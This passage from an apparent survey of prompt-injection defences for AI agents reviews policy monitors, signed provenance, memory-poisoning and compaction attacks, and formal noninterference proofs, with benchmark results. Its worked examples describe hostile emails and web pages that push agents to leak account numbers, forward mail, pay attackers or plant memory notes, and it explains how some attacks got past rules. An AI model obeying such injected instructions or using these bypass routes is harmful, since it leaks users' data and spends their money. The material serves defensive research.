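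2. The hostile email persuades the assistant to look up the account number. The third rule forbids this, so the monitor asks the user, who refuses.
3. The assistant tries to forward the day's mail to the attacker. The only rule for sending email requires Dana's address, so the monitor blocks the call. It returns an error message that repeats the user's request.
4. The assistant sends the summary to Dana, which the second rule allows.

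The second rule doesn't restrict the body of the email. If the user's request had required the account number, a hostile email could have got the assistant to include it in Dana's summary.

Singh and Srinivasa tested this gap with a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. They injected an instruction to send a file of secrets to the same service, and a rule that checked only the destination allowed the upload. They then blocked any upload containing a complete line from the file. In a larger set of tests, two attacks got past this check by sending a secret value without the rest of its line.

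A stricter rule accepted only the exact report the task called for. It blocked the attack in both runs, but it also rejected a harmless report with different formatting. When the rule ignored formatting, it accepted the harmless report and still blocked the attack. These last tests used only one attack and one harmless task. Such a rule is also possible only when someone knows in advance what the agent should send.

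### Rules that take history into account

Whether an email is safe can depend on what the agent read before writing it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that keeps a graph of events. Each message, tool call and result points back to the events that may have influenced it. Policies are sets of rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. Two rules of a policy might be:

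```
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first rule marks an event as tainted if it depends, directly or indirectly, on a tainted event. The second blocks any action that would send something outside if the action depends on both untrusted text and secret data. If the mail assistant has read a stranger's email and looked up the account number, this rule stops it from emailing anyone outside.

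Checking a Datalog policy of this kind always finishes and gives a single answer. In one test with 32 agents running at once, the median check took less than a millisecond. Developers can also search a policy for contradictions before using it.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the facts supplied to the policy accurately describe the events and their dependencies. The first condition fails if the agent's code opens a network connection that FORGE doesn't intercept.

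Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. One was the label policy from Fides, which blocks consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text. The other checks whether the user asked for this kind of action and whether its target comes from a trusted source. In all the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

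| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model chooses the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with the Fides policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE with the target policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

Most of the remaining successes with FORGE came from a Slack task in which AgentDojo counts attempted calls as successes, even though the monitor had blocked them all. Excluding those calls, 12 attacks succeeded with the Fides policy and 10 with the target policy, out of 4,745 runs each. All of them made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which the monitor doesn't check.

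The target policy also shows how hard it is to write good rules by hand. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy has to allow deleting whichever file is largest in the listing. But once the agent deletes that file and lists the folder again, another file is the largest, and the policy would allow deleting that one too. The researchers therefore added a rule that blocks the deletion if any listing the agent has read shows a different file as the largest.

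They also found a gap in the rules. In three runs without the reminder, an attack got the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates but had set a price limit, which no rule checked.

### When a model writes the policy

The rule that allows email only to Dana suits one request but would block the next. Nobody can write a policy by hand for every request, so some systems have a language model write them. The monitor still enforces the rules exactly as written, but nothing guarantees that they are the right rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem, because existing monitors give strong guarantees if the policy is correct, but nobody can yet fully verify a policy that a program has generated from ordinary language.

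*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that protects the policy writer from injections. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and any other information the developer has marked as trusted. It never reads the emails. For each tool, the model writes conditions on the arguments and an explanation that a person can check.

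In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent emails about work. The generated policy allows email only from Alice to addresses at her company, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids deleting anything. Small errors in such a policy can matter. A condition that only checks for "@work.com" somewhere in the address would also accept an address ending in "@work.com.example.net", a domain that belongs to someone else.

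Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype on 20 office tasks and averaged the results over five trials. The agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent did so even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test used only one such email, so it illustrates the design but is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed.

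A policy writer that never sees untrusted text can't foresee what that text will legitimately require. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who wants the agent to do whatever a manager's email asks. Our user's accountant poses the same problem. The developer could treat more information as trusted, but this brings back some of the risk. Even an email address can be long enough to contain instructions.

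A hijacked agent may also do harm without breaking the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Conseca's planner still reads untrusted text. An injection could make the planner guess what the policy allows and combine several harmless-looking actions into a harmful one.

FORGE can use a model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but its developers say this step carries no guarantee. They check the translation by having a second model that hasn't seen the original text describe each rule in ordinary language, and then comparing the description with the original. This can catch mistakes, but it relies on another model's judgement.

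### Letting the policy change during a task

Progent lets its policy writer read tool results, so it can adapt the policy during a task. Suppose the user asks the assistant to do what Alice's email says, and Alice wants a summary posted on Slack. The first policy allows only a search for her email. After the agent reads the email, the policy writer has to allow the Slack post as well.

A model proposes each policy change in two steps. It first decides, without reading the result of the latest tool call, whether that call could require an update. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then compares the new policy with the old one.

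Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that a policy *P* allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy *P*′ allows nothing that the old one blocked, and Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Between approvals, the successive policies therefore satisfy

*A*(*P*₀) ⊇ *A*(*P*₁) ⊇ *A*(*P*₂) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement. An email can cause the model to propose a harmful permission, but the permission doesn't take effect until someone approves it. The property doesn't guarantee that the first policy is sensible or that the approver will notice a bad request. An attacker might also get the model to remove permissions, which needs no approval, and so prevent the assistant from finishing its task.

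On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. According to Singh and Srinivasa, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of legitimate tools.

To represent a careless user, these main tests approved every expansion automatically, so confinement provided no protection. The 1.0% therefore mostly measures how well the policy-writing model resisted the attacks. When the researchers kept the first policy fixed, so that no email could influence it, attack success was 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success was zero, but the researchers assumed a careful reviewer who would reject any malicious address. Only 6% of updates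 were expansions, so a real user would receive fairly few approval requests.

Shi and colleagues also attacked the policy writer directly. One attack added an instruction telling the model to allow every tool if it was updating a policy. Another asked for a policy that permitted whatever the injected task needed. The third used AgentVigil, an automated method that searches for effective injections. All three raised the success rate only slightly when every policy expansion was approved automatically.

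### An outside test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test in June 2026. They work for LaunchSafe, whose agent-security tools use the same approach, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. In their AgentDojo runs, the small model Qwen2.5-7B acted as the agent and also wrote the policies. They used the same eight user tasks from each of three environments and ran each task three times.

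Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, in the hope that the policy writer would add it to the allowed calls. In the table, "completed" means the share of user tasks completed while under attack:

| Environment | No defence: attack success | Progent, stock attack: attack success | Progent, adaptive attack: attack success | No defence: completed | Progent, stock attack: completed | Progent, adaptive attack: completed |
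|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.0% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% | 27.1% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the stock one overall, probably as much because the attack was weak as because the defence was strong. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the polite wording meant to fool the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks, so they provide little evidence of how Progent would handle other tasks.

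Progent reduced usefulness much more than in Shi and colleagues' tests, perhaps because a 7B model writes poor policies. In the workspace tasks, it halved the completion rate even though no attack had succeeded without it. It also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The same paper compares seven defences that enforce rules outside the agent's model. This is a shortened version, with the model's role in Conseca taken from its own description:

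| System | What restricts the agent | Role of a model in the check | Protects confidentiality | Works with an existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-model design | Separation of the planner from untrusted text | None | Partly | No |
| CaMeL | Tags on values | None | Yes | No |
| Fides | Labels for trust and secrecy | None | Yes | No |
| RTBAS | Labels on the relevant context | Selects the relevant context | Yes | Partly |
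| Progent | Rules on tools and arguments | Writes and updates the rules | Partly | Yes |
| Conseca | Rules for one task | Writes the rules | Partly | No |
| FORGE | Datalog rules over past events | None, unless it translates the rules | Partly | Yes |

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for all seven systems comes mostly from fixed sets of attacks. Learned defences also looked strong on such tests until Nasr and colleagues tried adaptive attacks. A fixed rule should be harder to beat, because the attacker can't just reword an email until a classifier passes it, and has to reach the goal through permitted calls or corrupt the policy. But nobody had yet run a standardised, independent test of these systems with strong adaptive attacks. Narisetty and colleagues most wanted to see tests of an attack optimised with access to the model's weights and an attack that uses only calls the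 policy already allows.

### Tasks that change along the way

Fixed rules do well on AgentDojo partly because its tasks are predictable. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as requiring a change of plan partway through. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark require one, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a source other than the user, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. These tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools available.

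They tested Progent, CaMeL and DRIFT, a system from an overlapping group of researchers that plans in advance and has a validator judge departures from the plan. Here "completed" refers to tasks without an attack:

| Defence | GPT-4o: completed | GPT-4o: attack success | Gemini 2.5 Pro: completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attack success | Claude Sonnet 3.5: completed | Claude Sonnet 3.5: attack success |
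|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% | 60.0% | 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% | 33.3% | 3.1% |

With so many tools, Progent's policy writer often assigned the wrong permissions. The mistakes accumulated over a long task until the policy blocked nearly every useful tool. CaMeL couldn't complete any task because it commits to a program before reading anything. The systems completed so few tasks that their low attack success rates are weak evidence of security. Li and colleagues also concede that their attacks are weak against the newest models. They told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which removes a safeguard that some of these systems rely on.

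*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark built to generate new attacks, left CaMeL out of its AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each environment. It sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user's request leaves open. The request leaves open what action to take in 12 tasks, leaves open only the details in 30, and specifies everything in 18. A policy written from the request alone could closely fit the 18 fully specified tasks, but it would be too loose or too strict for most of the others.

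SARA, described in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), is designed to avoid this choice. It lets outside text suggest an action but allows the action only if the user's request and the results of earlier authorised calls support it. The mail assistant could therefore use a file name from an email without obeying a request in that email to send the file elsewhere. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in the four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. But SARA relies on judgements about what a text means and whether the request supports an action, and its developers don't assume that these are always right.

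### Rules that depend on uncertain judgements

Even a handwritten rule may need a classifier. For example, a rule against sending private information outside needs a way to determine which texts are private, and a classifier may output only a probability. A monitor can treat every probability above 50% as "yes", but this discards the difference between 51% and 99%.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give an example with two messages. A classifier puts the probability that a message contains confidential business information at 45% for the first and 25% for the second. The agent tries to send out text based on both. With a 50% threshold for each message, the monitor counts both as harmless and allows the call.

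The probability that at least one of the two messages is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 59% if the two judgements are independent. If the messages are never both confidential, it is 45% + 25% = 70%, which is the worst case. In both cases, a monitor that blocks calls with a risk above 50% should stop this one.

The same calculation for a longer task uses the Datalog rules. With *n* uncertain facts, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. The exact method finds the probability distribution over these combinations that matches the known rates and makes a violation most likely. This quickly becomes too slow as *n* grows, so the researchers use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts.

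They prove that the approximation never underestimates the worst case. Let *R*(*a*) be the true probability that action *a* leads to a violation, *R*′(*a*) the calculated bound and τ the highest risk the developer accepts. Since *R*(*a*) ≤ *R*′(*a*),

*R*′(*a*) ≤ τ implies *R*(*a*) ≤ τ.

So if the input rates are right, the monitor never allows an action whose risk exceeds τ. It may block some safe actions, because the actual risk may be far below the worst case.

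The failure rates for tools such as redaction programs come from tests. If a tool fails *k* times in *N* independent trials, the method uses an upper confidence limit on its failure rate. For five failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% limit is about 1.05%. If the agent relies on the tool ten times, the chance of at least one failure is at most about 10.5%, however the failures are related. A developer who knows that failures are independent, or that they tend to occur together, can use this to get a tighter bound.

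The method therefore needs no assumption about how errors are related, but it does assume that attackers can't cause them. The researchers consider this reasonable if a classifier reads only trusted text or reliably withstands the changes an attacker could make, and they leave checking the assumption to others. In the mail assistant, the bound could cover a classifier that looks for private information in the user's own files, but not a detector that reads strangers' email, because an adaptive attacker can raise that detector's failure rate.

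## Verifying where data came from

CaMeL, Fides and FORGE all depend on correct labels. If the program wrongly labels a stranger's address as trusted, the mail assistant can send email to it without breaking any rule. Cryptography can prevent some of these errors.

### What a signature establishes

To sign an email, software computes a short fingerprint of the text, called a hash, and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. An attacker can still resend an old message with its signature intact, so programs also check a timestamp or a counter to confirm that the message is new.

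Suppose that Dana, a real colleague of the user, works at a company whose mail server signs everything that leaves her account:

| What happens | Does the email pass as Dana's? |
|---|---|
| A stranger writes "Dana" in the sender's name field | No, the signature belongs to another address |
| Someone changes Dana's email on its way | No, the signature doesn't fit the text |
| Someone resends an email that Dana wrote last month | No, the timestamp is too old |
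| An attacker takes over Dana's account and writes an email | Yes |
| Dana forwards a stranger's email that contains instructions for the assistant | Yes |

If an attacker takes over Dana's account and sends an email, the signature is valid even though the email isn't from Dana. Dana is the sender when she forwards an email, but the instructions in it were written by a stranger. Checking a signature involves the same calculation whatever the words mean, so it can't show that a text is true, harmless or free of instructions.

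A valid signature also doesn't mean that the agent should act on a message. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a signed advertisement. Nobody has tampered with it, but the user never asked the agent to follow it.

### Signed prompts and a tamper-evident history

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, apply signatures to the agent's own steps. In the mail assistant, their scheme would work like this:

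1. The user asks for a summary of the day's mail. The agent program turns this request into a root prompt, attaches a policy based on the user's permissions and the organisation's rules, and signs both with the agent's key.
2. When the model chooses a tool call, the program derives a new prompt for it. The new prompt includes the text and signature of its parent and of the root, which ties it to the user's request.
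3. The program combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation. The new policy allows only what all three allow, and forbids whatever any of them forbids.
4. A checkpoint in front of the tool verifies the signature and blocks any call that the combined policy doesn't allow.
5. The tool signs its result, and the program adds the result to the agent's history.

The history is a hash chain. If *H*ₙ is the current hash, σ the signature on the call and *r* the result, the next hash is

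*H*ₙ₊₁ = SHA256(*H*ₙ ‖ σ ‖ *r*)

where ‖ joins pieces of data and SHA256 is a standard hash function. Each hash depends on everything before it, so inserting, deleting or changing an entry breaks the chain. A counter increases with each step, and the checkpoint rejects calls that carry an old number. Each history also belongs to one user or agent, and no other can add to it.

Rajagopalan and Rao prove that a derived prompt never has more permissions than its parent, and that anything a prompt forbids stays forbidden for all its descendants. No chain of tool calls can therefore reach a resource that the root prompt forbids. They also limit the length of the chain. The proofs are short because the intersection of several sets of permissions can't be larger than any one of them. Progent's confinement is similar, except that someone can approve an expansion of permissions.

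They report that the scheme detected 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead, but leave the details of the evaluation to a later version.

In their threat model, the attacker controls documents, databases and responses from outside services, and knows the tools and policies, but can't break signatures or hashes. This attacker could send the mail assistant a hostile email. The inbox tool would return the email in response to an authorised call, so the tool would sign it and the hash chain would remain valid. If the model followed the email's instructions, the program would sign the resulting prompt with the agent's own key. Every signature would be correct, so the cryptography wouldn't reveal the attack and only the policy could stop it.

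The paper's main example also depends on the policy. A document contains an instruction to search for a file of credentials, and a rule against names containing "credential" blocks the search. In another example, the same rule is supposed to block a file called `cred.txt`, but that name doesn't contain "credential". Rajagopalan and Rao call policy writing their biggest limitation, and acknowledge that the scheme doesn't verify intent or prevent "misuse of legitimate permissions". An optional language model can compare each step with the user's original request, but this is a learned defence, and they treat its result as advisory.

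The hash chain protects against someone who edits the agent's history directly or replays an old command, but not against false statements that enter the history through an ordinary email.

### Checking the origin of each argument

A single email can contain an address the assistant needs as well as instructions it should ignore. ROPE, published in August 2026, therefore checks the origin of individual arguments. Before any task begins, a language model lists the tools that change something and the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. The researchers reviewed this list. For each task, ROPE then works as follows:

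1. A model called the router reads the user's request and the list, but no tool results. It chooses a rule for each sensitive argument, which usually states where the value may come from.
2. As the agent works, ordinary code sorts what it reads by origin, using the platform's own records. The rules can accept three origins: the user's request, content from an authenticated source that the request names, and protected fields in the user's own records, such as past payments.
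3. Before a call that changes something, the code checks that each value with such a rule appears whole in an accepted text. If one doesn't, the code blocks the call.

Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to send a summary to the address in Dana's latest email. The router names Dana as a source. If a stranger's email gives a different address, the check rejects that address, however the stranger words the email.

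Ma and colleagues prove that an argument guarded in this way will never receive a value found only in text an attacker can write. The proof assumes that the list of sensitive arguments is complete and that the platform's records of origin are accurate. It also assumes that the agent doesn't copy untrusted values into records it later trusts, which ROPE can enforce by checking what the agent writes there.

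If an attacker has taken over Dana's email account, the assumption that records are truthful is false, and the attacker's address passes the check. An address in a stranger's email that Dana forwards would probably pass too, because ROPE labels each email as a single entry without reading it. ROPE is stricter with files and web pages, which may have several authors. It accepts nothing from them unless it can trace the whole text to an authenticated identity.

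On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 46.7% with no defence, 18.3% with DRIFT and 6.7% with Progent. Adapting the attacks to each defence made almost no difference against ROPE, but raised the success rate against DRIFT from 7.1% to 28.5% when the agent was Qwen3-235B.

These results depend on a strong router, Claude Opus 4.8. With three weaker routers, the agent completed 20.0% to 23.3% of tasks, and the attack success rate rose to as much as 5.8%. When the researchers stopped the routers from loosening any default rule, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed even fewer tasks with the weaker routers.

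Across AgentDojo, AgentDyn and all the models tested, 51 stock attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23 cases the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21 the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that an attacker could write. These cases don't contradict the proof, because none involved a guarded argument. ROPE also blocked a genuine electricity payment, because the company's account number appeared only in the bill.

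*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) follows values from one call to the next. It looks up every argument of a proposed call in a record of earlier values and builds a graph of how data may have moved. It then makes two checks. The path check looks for a route from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect and tries to cut it, usually by blocking the call. The effect check tests what the call would do against permissions derived from the user's request, including limits on arguments, budget and time.

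PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons across eight benchmarks and three models. On AgentDojo with a GPT model, the most successful kind of attack worked 8.1% of the time with PACE and 100% of the time without a defence. The agent completed almost as many tasks with PACE as without it. The highest attack success rate for PACE in the main results was 30.8%, on a version of InjecAgent. In a small adaptive test, attacks succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without PACE and on none with it.

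However, the theorem that PACE can cut these routes doesn't fully cover the version in these tests, because that version lets the effect check approve calls that the path check has blocked. In a smaller experiment, the path check alone stopped every attack on AgentDojo but reduced the share of tasks completed from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed 64.6% of tasks. Most of the useful protection therefore came from the effect check, which compares actions with the user's request. On the AgentDyn tasks in this experiment, even the full system halved the completion rate, from 66.7% to 33.3%.

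### The gap between reading and acting

ROPE and PACE work from the inputs and outputs of tools. Between one tool's output and the next tool's input, the model reads a long prompt and writes new text, which carries no label showing where its data came from.

If the model copies an address exactly, a program can find the texts that contain it, but not the reason the model chose it. Dana's email might mention two addresses, and a stranger might persuade the assistant by email to use the wrong one. ROPE would allow this, because both addresses appear in an accepted text. Ma and colleagues write that their guarantee "does not track the agent's derivation".

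Matching a value to its source fails if the model rewrites the text. PACE also searches for secret values in several mechanical encodings, such as hexadecimal, but it misses paraphrases, translations and short fragments. An argument that matches nothing becomes a new item in the graph with no link to its source, so the path guarantee doesn't cover it. The effect check may still block the call. ROPE blocks a guarded value that it can't match, even if the agent correctly worked it out from trusted data.

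Fides covers this gap by treating everything the planner has read as a possible influence, at the cost of label creep.

### Labels that have to last between sessions

Many agents save notes in one session and use them in another. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever someone mentions backups, and the agent saves this as a note in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The agent finds what appears to be its own note and sends the list.

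Louck calls it laundering when text loses the record of its untrusted origin. This can happen when the agent summarises the text, or when a trusted tool returns text that an attacker supplied. An attacker can also plant several items that seem to confirm one another.

Louck's system labels each item when the agent saves it, based on the channel the item came through. As in other label systems, a note or a tool's output is only as trusted as the least trusted material that went into it. When an untrusted item supplies a sensitive value, such as a payee, the agent can use that value only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action.

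To check the design, Louck used a program that explored every reachable state of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. None of the 3,270 states broke the security rule. When Louck removed the labelling at the time of saving, the program found a state that broke the rule. A further check supports extending the result to any number of items and sessions, but part of that argument was worked out by hand.

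In tests with eight language models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with Louck's system. They also succeeded 68% of the time against a stand-in for CaMeL and Fides, but this is weak evidence about those systems because Louck configured the stand-in to treat everything in memory as trusted.

Louck presents a two-source requirement as protection against a compromised source. In one test, a single compromised source couldn't get a hostile value approved, but two independent compromised sources succeeded 67% of the time. However, the published rule requires this confirmation only for values labelled untrusted, so a value that comes directly from a trusted tool is exempt. An attacker who controls that tool could therefore supply a hostile payee without a second source.

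### When a summary replaces the conversation

The record of who said what can also disappear within a session. When the history grows too long, the agent program has a model summarise it, a step called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (November 2026), Fei, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message. Progent derives its policy from the latest user message, so after compaction it may treat a stranger's words in the summary as the user's request.

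Fei and colleagues tested this with Progent writing a new policy for each request. In one test, the user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice comes from an attacker and states a different account number, but doesn't include an instruction to use it. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), while policies based on the user's own messages never did. When a newer model wrote the policies, those based on the summary still allowed the payment in 59% of cases.

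Better summaries help mainly against injected instructions. When an injected instruction contained the attacker's account number, two recent models flagged the number in 219 of the 220 summaries that included it. They rarely flagged an account number that the attacker had presented as ordinary data.

Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that has only the text to go by. Let *p*₁ be the probability that it accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p*₀ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

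*p*₁ − *p*₀ ≤ *d*

where *d* is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. It ranges from 0, when nobody can tell them apart, to 1, when they are always distinguishable. If *d* is 0.3 and the system accepts 90% of genuine records, it must accept at least 60% of forged ones. If the attacker imitates genuine records perfectly, it must accept both equally often.

The researchers solve this by giving the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The program uses a secret key to tag each user message when it arrives, and copies the tagged messages unchanged across the compaction. A gate then checks that the messages are authentic, complete and in order. If they are, the policy writer receives only those messages. If any check fails, the agent cannot make any tool calls. The agent still reads the summary.

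In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, seven attacks succeeded when the policy came from the summary. When the gate was in place and the agent read the summary, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 13 of the user's tasks instead of nine.

OpenAI made a related change to Codex on 15 October. The model that reviews the agent's tool calls now treats summaries as the assistant's words, not the user's. When the researchers tampered with the summaries, a version from before the change approved 5 of 33 hostile calls, and a later version approved none. The researchers' own version of such a filter still accepted old user messages that an attacker replayed through a file the agent could write to, but the gate rejected those messages.

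Like CaMeL, the gate trusts everything in a user's message, including pasted text.

If an attacker takes over Dana's account, a verified record of origin still lets the user find every action that relied on her emails and stop trusting the account. It also limits the attacker to the authority that the user gave Dana. If the user allowed her email to supply an address for the summary, the attacker can redirect the summary, but can't make the assistant look up the account number if the policy forbids it. The email may still contain lies, and the assistant may repeat them in its summary.

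## Machine-checked security proofs for agents

Proofs about whole agents establish a property of the program around the model. They treat the model as an arbitrary function, even one whose answers an attacker chooses, so they hold however developers trained the model.

ROPE's guarantee about guarded arguments is a small proof of this kind. A proof about a whole agent must cover every possible run of the agent's loop, and people easily miss a case in such a long argument. Researchers therefore use a program, Lean or Isabelle/HOL, to check these proofs.

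### A small language for agents

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, present the current version of LLMbda, a programming language for agents with security theorems checked in Lean. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made up of functions, with a conversation and four operations on it:

- `send` adds a prompt to the conversation.
- `recv` samples the model's response, adds it to the conversation and runs it as code. The response can also be plain data, such as a word or a number.
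- `fork` runs part of the program on a copy of the conversation and then restores the original.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

The symbol `@` stands for `send` followed by `recv`. Values can have the labels "U" for untrusted and "S" for secret. In simplified notation, a mail assistant might try to send Dana the topic of an email like this:

```
let email = ["U"]: read_inbox in
let topic = fork (clear; @("Name the topic of this email: " + email)) in
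assert ["S"] topic;
send_email "dana@example.com" topic
```

The second line gives the model a separate, empty conversation for the email, so the email never enters the main one. This is the dual-model design, written into the program instead of built into the system. The third line accepts a secret topic but not an untrusted one. The topic came from a conversation that contained the email, so it has the label "U" and the program stops at this line.

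A conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything the program has sent to it. Each response gets at least that label, and so does anything computed by code in the response. If a secret determines whether the program sends a message, the conversation must already have the label "S".

Garby and colleagues demonstrate this rule with a program that first prompts the model to remember that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends a second message saying that *x* is true. Finally, it prompts the model for *x*. The interpreter blocks the second message. Raising the conversation's label instead wouldn't prevent the leak, because when the secret is false, the program skips that message, so the conversation stays public and the answer reveals the secret. CaMeL's gap with skipped branches has the same cause.

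### What noninterference guarantees

The main theorem is a form of noninterference. It concerns two versions of a program's starting data that differ only in something an observer is not allowed to see, such as the user's bank balance. A model's answers are random, so the theorem compares the probabilities μ₀(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) that the observer sees result *q* in the two versions. Ideally, they would be equal for every *q*.

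In practice a policy check may stop some runs, and whether it does can depend on the balance. The theorem is therefore termination-insensitive, which means that a secret may influence whether a run finishes but nothing else. Formally, there is always a third set of probabilities ω, with a total of at most 1, such that for every *q*

μ₀(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and μ₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*)

Suppose the model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the program publishes the answer. If the balance is high, every run finishes. If it is low, a check stops the runs in which the answer is "yes". The probabilities of publishing "yes" and "no" are then ½ and ½ for a high balance, and 0 and ½ for a low one. Setting ω to ½ for each answer satisfies both conditions, so the theorem allows this program. The theorem rules out a program that always publishes "yes" for a high balance and "no" for a low one, because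 ω would have to be 1 for each answer, a total of 2.

The difference between the two versions, measured as ½ Σ |μ₀(*q*) − μ₁(*q*)|, can't exceed the average of their probabilities of not finishing. In the first example, both numbers are ¼. If the program always finishes, the two versions look identical to the observer.

Stopped runs can still leak a secret bit by bit if untracked code keeps restarting the program, as it does in CaMeL. An LLMbda agent can run its retry loop inside the language, where error messages keep their labels when they pass into the next attempt.

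To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running a program. It skips any computation as soon as that computation's label rises above what the observer may see, and returns an empty result instead. Run this way, the program gives the same probabilities for both sets of starting data and finishes at least as often as the real program. These probabilities can therefore serve as ω.

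The theorem assumes nothing about what the model writes, including any code, but it does assume that the probability of each response depends only on the conversation so far. A provider that secretly carried memory from one conversation to another would break this assumption.

A program can also remove a value's "U" label by endorsing the value, such as a quarantined model's choice from a fixed list. Endorsement necessarily weakens the trust guarantee, but a further theorem shows that it can't weaken the secrecy guarantee, regardless of what the attacker writes or the program endorses.

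To test whether such a strict language is usable, the researchers used it to write an agent called Randori. The agent gets a program from a model, repeats trial runs in an artificial environment until the program works, and only then runs it on the real data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of attack-free runs, while CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policy checks and 66.7% without them. Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

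The comparison favours Randori somewhat, because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies. The benchmark's attacks are also too weak to test the policies much, because they succeeded in only five of 622 scored cases even with CaMeL's checks turned off.

### An assistant that is supposed to disclose something

Noninterference rules out some useful agents. Suppose a user wants an assistant to answer every meeting request with the user's calendar. An attacker who requests a meeting will receive a reply that depends on private data, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is doing what the user wants. A developer could add an exception for the calendar, but would have to write such exceptions for every task.

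Calling the assistant insecure whenever it obeys an injection would also be too strict. Suppose an attacker's email contains no meeting request but tells the assistant to send the calendar, and the assistant does. The attacker has learned only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The reference agent still reads that text as data, so it answers genuine meeting requests. An agent is relatively secure if all its leaks also occur in the reference agent. Dongol's framework for proving this, PlanTERS, covers agents whose plan is complete before they read anything untrusted.

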